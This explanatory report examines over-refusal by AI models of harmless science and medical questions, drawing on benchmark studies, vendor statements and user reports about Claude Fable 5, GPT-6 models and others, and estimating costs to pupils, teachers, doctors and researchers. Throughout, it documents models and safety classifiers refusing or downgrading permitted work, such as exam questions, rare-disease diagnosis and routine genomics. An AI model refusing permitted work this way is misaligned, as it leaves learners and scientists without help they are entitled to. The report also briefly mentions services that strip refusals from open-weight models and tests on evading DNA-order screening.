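# Who bears the cost when AI models refuse harmless science questions, and do refusals push users to less safeguarded tools?

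## Why do AI models refuse harmless science questions?

Companies build AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to withhold help with biological and chemical weapons. The same protections also affect people with harmless requests, such as someone trying to understand a lab result, a pupil with a biology question, or a doctor checking a clinical point. This is usually called over-refusal, which means that a model, or a filter attached to it, declines, blocks or downgrades a harmless request.

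AI models also refuse harmless questions outside science, and cybersecurity researchers complained about this before biologists did. Much of the public record on biology refusals concerns one model, Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked.

### What the user runs into

Some refusals come from the model itself, which the developer has trained to turn down certain kinds of request. The user sees the refusal as an ordinary reply. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model it released in September, covers mistaken refusals of legitimate requests on sensitive or easily misread topics, as well as answers with needless caveats. OpenAI found that the new model did better here than its GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. It ran the safety tests with the outer filters switched off, so the result covers only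 trained refusals and doesn't show how often users of OpenAI's ChatGPT are blocked when they ask biology questions.

The outer filters are safety classifiers, smaller automated models that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous, whatever the main model would have done with them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Fable 5, a flagged prompt never reached the main model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover stored memory, uploaded files and web search results as well as the user's latest message, so a user can trigger the filter with text that somebody else wrote. A harmless request that a classifier flags is a false positive.

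To build such a filter, Anthropic first writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, that sort content into allowed and safeguarded. It then generates training data from those rules and trains the classifier on that data. Some models have a second stage. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity on Claude Opus 5, in which a probe reads the main model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to another model, which judges the request and the answer.

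A classifier can block a request that the model itself would answer. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, in part by asking it for help evading the safety screening on commercial DNA orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version with its biology classifiers off refused only 2.1% of these requests, while every version with the full safeguards refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a revised version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A harmless question also has to pass both safeguards, so loosening one won't prevent refusals that come from the other.

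A provider can also use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation stays on the weaker model, one of Anthropic's Opus series, until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface get a plain refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. The same harmless question can therefore get a slightly worse answer in Anthropic's apps and no answer through the programming interface.

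How much a user loses when a fallback model answers depends on the request. A strong older model will probably handle a textbook question about cell division just as well, but the gap can be wide on long research tasks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of Fable 5's successor, reports that the new model scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, while Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The true difference may be larger, because Anthropic left the safeguards on and Opus 5 did the biology tasks in the new model's run wherever the safeguards intervened.

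Refusals also have a small financial cost. Where Anthropic bills by usage, it charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before any output appears. It bills the Opus answer separately, with a credit towards the cost of the switch. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but it does not charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifier stops at the same point. It also says biology was among the categories with the fewest false positives as of September 2026, but gives no rate.

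### Why harmless science looks dangerous

Protective and harmful work in biology share vocabulary, materials and methods. Knowledge or work that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A question about growing that pathogen can read the same whether it comes from a vaccine developer or from someone who means to release it. Anthropic also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

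Newer research makes the overlap harder to avoid. Gene therapy uses adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The models outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. This ability is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Filters can't rely much on a user's stated purpose either, because skilled attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

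The classifier caught questions about symptoms because Anthropic gave it a safety margin. Biology requests range from plainly benign to plainly harmful, with dual-use requests in between, and the classifier needs a boundary somewhere in that range. If Anthropic put the boundary exactly where dual-use work begins, small classifier errors would let dual-use requests through. So the company moves the boundary towards the benign end and blocks a band of requests that it considers very likely harmless. The classifier is working as designed when it blocks harmless requests in that band. Better training can narrow the band, because a classifier that separates benign from dual-use requests more accurately needs a smaller margin.

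The filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, covered a narrower range of content. They targeted extended, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not intend them to block general scientific discussion or educational content. Even so, Anthropic warned in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* that they would sometimes flag normal messages. Part of the problem was the form of the messages, because encoded strings, the long identifiers that programmers' tools generate, and very intricate instructions can all resemble attempts to evade a filter. Anthropic also suggested that users whose applications did not need biology or chemistry rephrase to avoid those subjects where possible. A software company can easily follow that advice, but it doesn't help a biology teacher, who has to discuss the subject.

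### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

By the time of Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons questions would be enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at real laboratory science. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning the ability to cause harm beyond what that person could get without the model.

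Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew were too broad, rather than delay the model for weeks or months to refine them. Most requests on biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which made it an acceptable stand-in. In the launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they fired, on average, in less than 5% of sessions.

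In August the company described the same launch setting as one with almost all biology queries blocked. Both statements can be true, because the 5% is an average over all users, including the many who use Claude to write code or draft letters and never mention biology. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve biology and that the safeguards fire in 95% of them. Biology then adds only 1.9 percentage points to the overall average, and the total can still be below 5%. An average below 5% limits how often the safeguards can fire in biology sessions only if those sessions make up more than 5% of the total. Even if they made up 10%, the safeguards could be firing in nearly half of them.

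The 5% includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so it is not a false positive rate either. It also combines biology and chemistry requests with cybersecurity requests and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. A biology student could learn almost nothing from it about how often Fable 5 would answer their questions.

Users complained within a day, and Claburn (2026) collected several of their reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, for the technology site The Register. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter fired on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He had ruled out files and program code as the cause. Stored memory, which the classifiers also read, is a possible explanation.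 Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the word "cancer" had set off the filter. These individual reports cannot establish a rate, but a low average refusal rate can hide accounts like the one Famulare described, where nearly every session trips the filter. Anthropic did not immediately answer Claburn's request for figures on refusals, but a spokesperson later acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict.

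Two months later, Anthropic released a retrained classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, describing benign uses in detail, and trained the new version on new data. Anthropic turned it on in its own apps on 6 August and announced it the next day, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Anthropic said the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It expected users to see far fewer interruptions on lab results, symptoms and biology for education, and health professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which was now Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some very low-risk questions would also still fall within the safety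 margin.

The 85% is a relative reduction, measured by Anthropic itself. If nearly all biology queries fell back at launch, and the questions in Anthropic's tests resembled ordinary use, then roughly one biology query in seven still fell back afterwards, though this is a rough inference, not a published figure. In August, Anthropic applied the 85% to all biology fallbacks, but in September it said the classifiers now fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about *elementary* biology and medicine. If the September wording is accurate, the improvement went to people with school-level and medical questions, and a doctoral student in virology may have gained very little.

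### Claude and GPT in December 2026

Anthropic's current model for general use, Fable 5.2, keeps this arrangement. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for organisations it has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the biology and cybersecurity safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells customers on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, to expect an Opus answer to many queries on both subjects, so a virologist who pays for Fable 5.2 may be using Opus 5 for much of the day. Anthropic does not switch people who choose Opus 5 to another model for biology requests because it considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field, though Opus 5 has its own safety systems.

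Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both meet the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, a level below the "Critical" one they reach in cybersecurity. OpenAI describes its general approach as a stack of trained refusals, safety classifiers and later detection of misuse, and SecureBio's tests confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra has the first two for biology. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter boundary, covering a wider range of dual-use subjects, to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can ask the same model the same question and get different treatment.

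Claude and GPT run on servers that their makers or partners control, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. They can leave out the classifiers and also remove the trained refusals. Removing the refusals is called abliteration, and Claburn found a company already offering it as a service.

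## Whose questions get blocked?

No AI provider publishes its refusals by type of user, so nobody outside the companies knows how many students, teachers or scientists run into them. Outsiders can send a model harmless questions, record which ones it refuses, and infer who would usually ask them. A question about natural selection probably comes from a school pupil, and a request to analyse virus sequences probably comes from a laboratory. These inferences can be wrong, since adults also ask about natural selection and a virologist may need a reminder of first-year chemistry. Public complaints are a worse guide, because the people who make them are rarely typical. The biologists Claburn quoted in June were established scientists, and school pupils don't usually report it when a model refuses a homework question.

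### Medical exams and rare diseases

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed results on Fable 5 with its launch filters. It compares Fable 5 with its predecessors Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight biomedical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most evaluations count a refusal as a wrong answer, but Okonkwo and colleagues recorded refusals separately and used the same rule to detect them in all four models.

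| Benchmark | What it asks | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions about a research abstract that comes with the question | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedXpertQA Text | Specialist board exam questions | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
| RareBench | Rare disease diagnosis from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |
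| MedXpertQA MM | Specialist exam questions with images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| PathVQA | Questions about microscope images of tissue | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |
| VQA-RAD | Questions about radiology images | 179 | 0 |
| SLAKE | Questions about radiology images | 250 | 0 |

The other three models refused between 0.0% and 0.4% of questions on the four text benchmarks. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, counting refusals as misses, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. When Fable 5 answered, it was right 96.6% of the time.

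Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were for Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam, which covers the basic science students learn before they start work with patients. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of the 222 refusals but only 45.1% of the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered. Fable 5 therefore refused about 205 of the 679 Step 1 questions (30%) but only 17 of the other 594 (3%). A student revising basic science was about ten times as likely to be refused as one revising how to treat patients.

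The result is nearly the same for the specialist questions with images, which were labelled under a different scheme. Basic science accounted for 62.5% of the refusals and 13.6% of the answered questions, which works out at roughly 20 refusals among 70 basic science questions (29%) and 12 among the other 330 (4%). Okonkwo and colleagues read the refused questions and found that many used a patient's story to ask about a mechanism, such as the structure of an antibody or how a drug acts on its receptor, so a clinical setting was evidently not enough to prevent a refusal.

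About 70% of the Step 1 questions got through, so the classifier can't have treated all preclinical science as biology, although Anthropic later said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Fable 5 refused none of the radiology questions and two-fifths of the questions about tissue under a microscope, so a pathologist would probably have noticed the filter much more than a radiologist. Okonkwo and colleagues found no pattern in which tissue questions it refused.

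RareBench was the extreme case. The prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system helping a specialist, listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 gave a usable answer in only six of 1,122 cases. The other models refused none and ranked the correct disease first in 21% to 28% of cases. Okonkwo and colleagues then resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases to Fable 5 in plainer words, without the clinical role. It still refused 1,011 of them, so a doctor who reworded a refused question this way would have been refused again about nine times in ten.

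The paper reports that refusals depended on the kind of disease. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, and 48.8% from a smaller collection in which the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases such as lupus. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they come from the rerun in plainer words. A rate of 48.8% among the 82 cases in the smaller collection leaves 42 that Fable 5 did not refuse, while the original prompt left only seven in the whole benchmark. Across all four collections, the reported rates add up to 1,011 refusals among 1,115 cases, which matches the rerun's totals. The large difference between diseases therefore appeared only with the plainer wording. With the original wording, Fable 5 refused almost every case whatever the disease.

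The people most likely to ask about those children are paediatric specialists and parents. Neither group could easily have predicted which questions Fable 5 would answer. Of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same collection, it answered two and refused one.

Okonkwo and colleagues sent each question once through Anthropic's programming interface, where refused questions were not passed on to Opus 4.8. A student who asked one of those refused questions in the Claude app would normally have received an answer from Opus 4.8, while one using a tutoring site built on Claude might have received no answer. Exam questions are also tidier than what students type, so a 30% refusal rate on Step 1 questions does not mean that medical students saw 30% of their own questions refused.

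### School and college science

The best evidence on younger learners is a much smaller test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which an author using the name seconds0 posted within days of the launch. The author put 120 questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. They were the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on school, college and professional subjects.

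Opus 4.8 answered every question. Fable 5's filter blocked 43: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. It also blocked none in computer security, so the cybersecurity filter was far less sensitive than the biology one, at least on textbook questions.

The blocked questions were ordinary coursework. One was about what happens to a population of giraffes when a change in the environment favours the tallest. Others covered the electron transport chain, which cells use to release energy from food, and how long muscles take to rebuild their stores of phosphocreatine after hard exercise. A chemistry question was about how many phases can exist together at equilibrium in a three-component mixture. It's hard to see how any of the answers could help someone build a weapon.

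The filter blocked 32 of the 45 questions in school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. This contrast is much better supported than the author's most striking finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, the subject it was presumably meant to guard. With 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten, so the sample is too small to establish the difference. The questions were not a random sample, and the author ran each one only once. The author also warned that Anthropic could retune the filter at any time, which it did two months later.

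Professional testing companies got similar results in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that one of them, Vals AI, saw Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology questions. Fable 5 refused graduate-level science questions as well as school-level ones. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. The score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least about 38% of the test.

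### Professional research before August 2026

The launch filters also flagged requests from scientists, including some that weren't about biology. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes an attempt to convert a program called salmon from the programming language C++ to Rust. Biologists use salmon to measure gene activity from RNA sequencing data. Patro wrote a long description of the job, with instructions for building and testing the new version. Fable 5 flagged it immediately and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already used Opus models to convert other programs from the same lab with little trouble. The genomics vocabulary in the description most likely triggered the biology classifier. If so, the filter also affected programmers who work for biologists.

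Other models besides Fable 5 also turned away professional work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* covers 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. LatchBio, which works on AI agents for biology, had 14 specialists write 61 routine analysis tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that looked like normal research but concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often.

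In this test, the provider's outer filter blocked 40% of the researchers' routine tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only another 4% after it had started reasoning.

Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concludes that the filters react to surface wording, such as the word "pathogen", and miss the underlying biology. The correlation alone doesn't prove that, because it would also appear if some providers set stricter thresholds. The higher refusal rate on routine work is better evidence, because the specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them. A scientist who describes honest work in the normal terms of the field is therefore more likely to be refused than someone who deliberately avoids those terms.

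It also became harder to get answers on routine tasks, relative to hazardous ones, as the required laboratory containment rose from level 1 (for organisms that don't usually cause disease) to level 3 (for dangerous pathogens that can spread through the air). Infectious disease researchers were therefore worse off than those who work with harmless microbes.

Public health laboratories belong to the first group. They sequence the genomes of viruses and bacteria to follow outbreaks, and they increasingly have more data than they can analyse. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance* covers about 4,800 runs of such analysis tasks. Refusals ranged from none to nearly a third of tasks depending on the provider and the harness, so whether an outbreak analyst gets help could depend more on the product they use than on what they ask.

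### After the August 2026 update

The launch filters blocked questions from school pupils, medical students, doctors and research scientists. The retrained classifier of August 2026 allowed the learners' questions but still blocked the researchers'. Anthropic intended this separation, and it checked that the new version still fired on dual-use research.

Independent tests support the half of this account about researchers. LatchBio ran all its biology benchmarks on Fable 5.1 when the model came out on 1 September, for 10,552 runs in total. Fable 5.1 refused every long task and nearly all the drug development and biosecurity tasks. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. It almost always refused work on how viruses escape immunity, how microbes resist drugs and how pathogens adapt to new hosts.

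Other scientists had much less trouble. Fable 5.1 never refused a task on model organisms, species such as mice and zebrafish that biologists study as stand-ins for others. It seldom refused to write analysis code or choose a statistical test, and it would count the differences between a genome and a reference sequence. But it did refuse to interpret human genomes for the kind of work clinical geneticists do, such as working out what extra or missing copies of a gene mean for disease, or how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. LatchBio describes the risk in this human genetics work as less clear than the risk in work on pathogens.

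The software used to run the model also mattered. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tasks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell. LatchBio suggests that the data's contents triggered the refusals. If that is right, wording a request carefully won't help a researcher much.

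The evidence that learners are now blocked less often comes from Anthropic's own testing. LatchBio's benchmarks contain professional work and no homework, so they could not have detected blocks on learners' questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the MedQA or MMLU tests on the new classifier, although the 120 MMLU questions would be easy to rerun. Anthropic's claim is plausible because it rewrote the rules with learners in mind, but it is less clear how much blocking has fallen.

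Because the update mainly reduced blocks for learners and patients, professionals must now account for a larger share of the remaining blocks, even if none of them was refused more often than before. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 of every 100 blocks at launch hit elementary questions and 10 hit professional ones. If the update removed 85% of the elementary blocks and none of the others, about 14 elementary and 10 professional blocks would remain, and the professional share would rise from 10% to more than 40%. A virologist's question is now much more likely to be blocked than a pupil's, but pupils and patients may still outnumber virologists among the people who see a block because there are so many more of them.

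The remaining blocks also differ in whether Anthropic intends them. Anthropic considered the blocked giraffe question a false positive and set out to fix it. Its help page lists drug design as dual-use, so when the classifier blocks a drug developer, it is usually working as Anthropic intends. A drug developer with a harmless project still gets a weaker model or no answer. Anthropic's false positive count could therefore fall close to zero without any improvement for these users.

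The classifier blocks questions by subject, whether they come from learners or professionals, because it can't reliably identify who is asking. Advanced virology students and their lecturers are therefore likely to be refused along with researchers, though their questions may have textbook answers. So is an amateur who wants to understand how flu viruses change from year to year. A professional zebrafish biologist, however, may hardly notice the filter.

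A virologist's chances of getting an answer depend on the provider, and may change within weeks on the same product. In September, LatchBio reported that the current version of xAI's Grok 4.6 had the best result of any model it had tested on a combined score for refusing disguised hazardous requests and completing routine research. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done significantly worse.

There is too little public data on the newest models to show whether the pattern has held. In November, LatchBio's *Researching and Improving AI Agents for Biology* reported that Fable 5.2 passed 17.7% of 64 research tasks on respiratory viruses, compared with 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 30.2% for the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap between the two Claude models is less than one task. The summary of results doesn't include refusal rates, so the low pass rates could reflect refusals, wrong answers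 or both. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra used requests that the model was supposed to refuse, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI's current filters block harmless questions.

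## What does a refusal cost students, teachers and people learning on their own?

A refusal rate counts a refusal that wastes ten seconds the same as one that ends somebody's interest in a subject. The question "How does a virus enter a cell?" can show the difference. Most biology textbooks give the short answer. A protein on the virus's surface attaches to a receptor, a molecule on the cell's surface, and then either the virus fuses with the cell's membrane or the cell engulfs it.

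Fable 5's launch filter would probably have blocked this question, since it blocked 11 of 15 textbook virology questions in June. The retrained filter, which Anthropic designed to allow educational biology, should let it through. But a follow-up question could still be refused. For example, the question of why most bird flu viruses spread badly between people is about how a virus adapts to a new host, and LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 almost always refused research tasks on that subject.

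### The parts of the cost

The most obvious effect of a refusal is lost time, which nobody appears to have measured. The delay should be short when a fallback model answers, but it grows if the user wants the original model back. Anthropic says editing the earlier message before retrying often helps, but the user may have to guess which words to change, and the trigger may not be in the message.

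Learners lose little from a weaker answer when the question is elementary. The medical exam results from Okonkwo and colleagues imply that all three comparison models correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused (81%). One of the three was Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time. These results only measure exam performance, and no one has checked whether learners understand less from a fallback's explanations. Learners are worse off when they get no answer, as can happen on a tutoring site without a fallback.

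Some people drop the question after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large public collections of real chatbot conversations to estimate how many. AI models can respond differently to the same message, so the collections contain near-identical requests that a model refused in one conversation and answered in another. Kireyev compared how often users wrote again after each kind of reply, adjusting for differences in what they had asked.

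In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, where about 17 of every 100 refused users left who would have stayed if the model had answered. For the January 2024 version, the figure was about 10. These estimates are adjusted because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies. On a model called Koala-13b, the adjustment reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

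These figures are a poor guide to science learners. They cover messages that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, sent to older models by users who were often enthusiasts and testers. The logs also don't show whether somebody who closed the chat opened a textbook or lost interest. And the method works only if a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same question, so it can't measure the effect of a filter that blocks all high-school biology, as Fable 5's apparently did in June.

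A refusal might also teach a pupil that ordinary biology is dangerous, or shameful to ask about. Nobody has tested this on pupils, but the way models word their refusals makes it plausible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the replies. Most refusals (70%) gave a moral reason, such as harm or illegality, which puts the fault on the request. Only 6% cited the provider's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the rate had fallen to 4% or less.

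A moral reason is appropriate for refusing a harmful request, but a model that gives one for refusing a harmless question accuses the person of something they haven't done. Filters can do this too. In the June test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a blocked question produced an error message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". That could reasonably confuse a pupil who asked about giraffes and natural selection. The Claude app only announces that the model has changed, and the answer that follows probably undoes most of the harm.

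Finally, refusals can make people worry about being flagged, though the nearest evidence comes from mental health. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. When one user remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot told him to see a doctor, and he began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user felt shame the first time this happened.

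Only six of the interviewees were users, and they were talking about intimate matters, so the interviews can't show how many biology students would worry. Users in the survey gave a set of refusals an average rating of 3.64 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). That is only slightly below the midpoint, even in a field where people are often vulnerable. The worry does have some basis, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A student who asks one question about viruses is unlikely to be flagged, but can't easily know that.

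### User satisfaction and learning

The most careful experiment on how people react to refusals is Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!* They recruited 480 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and collected eight ratings from each, or 3,840 in total. Participants chose everyday topics, such as classic jokes, and read a question along with an imaginary motive for asking it. The motive could be harmless, such as compiling a humour book, or malicious, such as looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. They then saw one of five prepared replies:

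- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information
- a partial answer, which gave general information without usable detail and never mentioned that it was holding anything back
- a full answer

People liked full answers best, even when they were playing a malicious role. Partial answers came second. Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with full answers, partial answers lowered people's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did.

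The imaginary motive made very little difference overall. Whether the reply matched people's expectations mattered most. But a person pretending to compile a humour book loses nothing when the model refuses, unlike a student with an exam the next morning. The experiment therefore can't rule out that real users with honest reasons mind refusals more than other people do.

Zheng and colleagues found that the kind of reply people saw strongly predicted what they considered ethically appropriate, even after accounting for the motive. If adults take moral cues from a chatbot's behaviour, a fourteen-year-old who knows less about the subject may too.

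The ratings show whether people felt helped and would use the model again, which matters for whether they keep asking questions, but nobody tested what they had learned. The kind of refusal people liked best could be the worst for learners. For example, a student may be satisfied with a vague account of how viruses enter cells, not realize that anything is missing, and then leave out the receptor in an exam. A student who gets a flat refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

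*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand secondary-school students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did better on practice problems than students who never had one, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that guided students with questions kept the practice gain and removed the later loss. So a student who doesn't get an answer from an AI model hasn't necessarily learned less. But the guided version still helped students towards the answer, while a safety filter that blocks the question gives no hints.

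### Refusals in classrooms

No study appears to have measured how often AI models refuse harmless science questions in classrooms or tutoring tools, or how those refusals affect pupils' learning. Research on AI safety in schools mostly concerns models giving pupils content they should have withheld. For *MinorBench* (2025), a test of risks to children, researchers interviewed two primary-school teachers who had tried chatbots in science classes. Both worried about pupils exploring inappropriate topics.

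In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 2,639 school scenarios, each with a harmful aim hidden in an ordinary task for a pupil or teacher. The ten models they tested gave risky help 40.5% of the time on average. Adding a list of school-specific risks to one safety filter brought the rate on a smaller sample down to 11.7%. Because every request had a harmful aim, a filter that also blocked honest homework would have scored just as well.

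*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) studies cybersecurity filters that stop users from manipulating an LLM tutor, and it treats the filters' false positives as a direct harm to teaching.

The best-documented case of over-refusal in a teaching tool is Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies teaching materials in England. Clark, Benton and colleagues explain in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) that a separate AI model checks each section of a lesson as Aila writes it, without seeing the teacher's request. If the checking model finds any sign of seriously harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons or harmful substances, it blocks the lesson and ends the session. Teachers who repeatedly trigger these blocks lose access to lesson planning.

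Oak deliberately made the checker oversensitive because some pupils are only five. Clark and colleagues give the example of a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction", which the checker may block on its title alone. The lesson might have covered the ethics of such weapons, a topic on the religious studies syllabus for 15- and 16-year-olds. Teachers had created 45,000 lessons with Aila by the time of the paper, but the paper doesn't report how many lessons the checker blocked by mistake.

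### How many students and teachers use AI

Surveys show how many people could run into a refusal, but not how many do. The broadest figure comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. In 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

American surveys find similar or higher use. In a RAND survey of 1,214 students from middle school to college, 62% used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May, according to MeriTalk SLG. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 54% used chatbots for schoolwork, and CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* notes that one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way.

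These figures cover all school subjects, so the number of students who use AI for science must be lower. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 68% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use tools made for the general public, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Safeguards designed with adult misuse in mind therefore affect students too. But multiplying these numbers by Fable 5's refusal rates would be wrong, because most students probably use other models.

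Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found that 66% of natural science teachers in US public schools had used AI for work in the 2024–25 school year, compared with 60% of all teachers. Across all subjects, 37% used it at least monthly to prepare lessons, and 32% used AI weekly. Nobody appears to have counted adults who study science with AI on their own.

### The same question for three people

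Suppose a sixteen-year-old is revising at home and a chatbot refuses to explain how a virus enters a cell. The textbook has a diagram, and a teacher can explain it the next day. The student probably loses a few minutes and is somewhat confused about why the question was a problem.

Not every student has that much support. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students in about half the countries with data receive more help from teachers in science lessons than in 2015. But support from families has fallen since 2022 almost everywhere, particularly for boys and disadvantaged students, and in most countries head teachers are more worried about teacher shortages than in 2018. Better-off students are also more likely to learn at school how to judge what AI models tell them, which may help them recognise a mistaken refusal. The same refusal therefore probably harms a disadvantaged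 student more.

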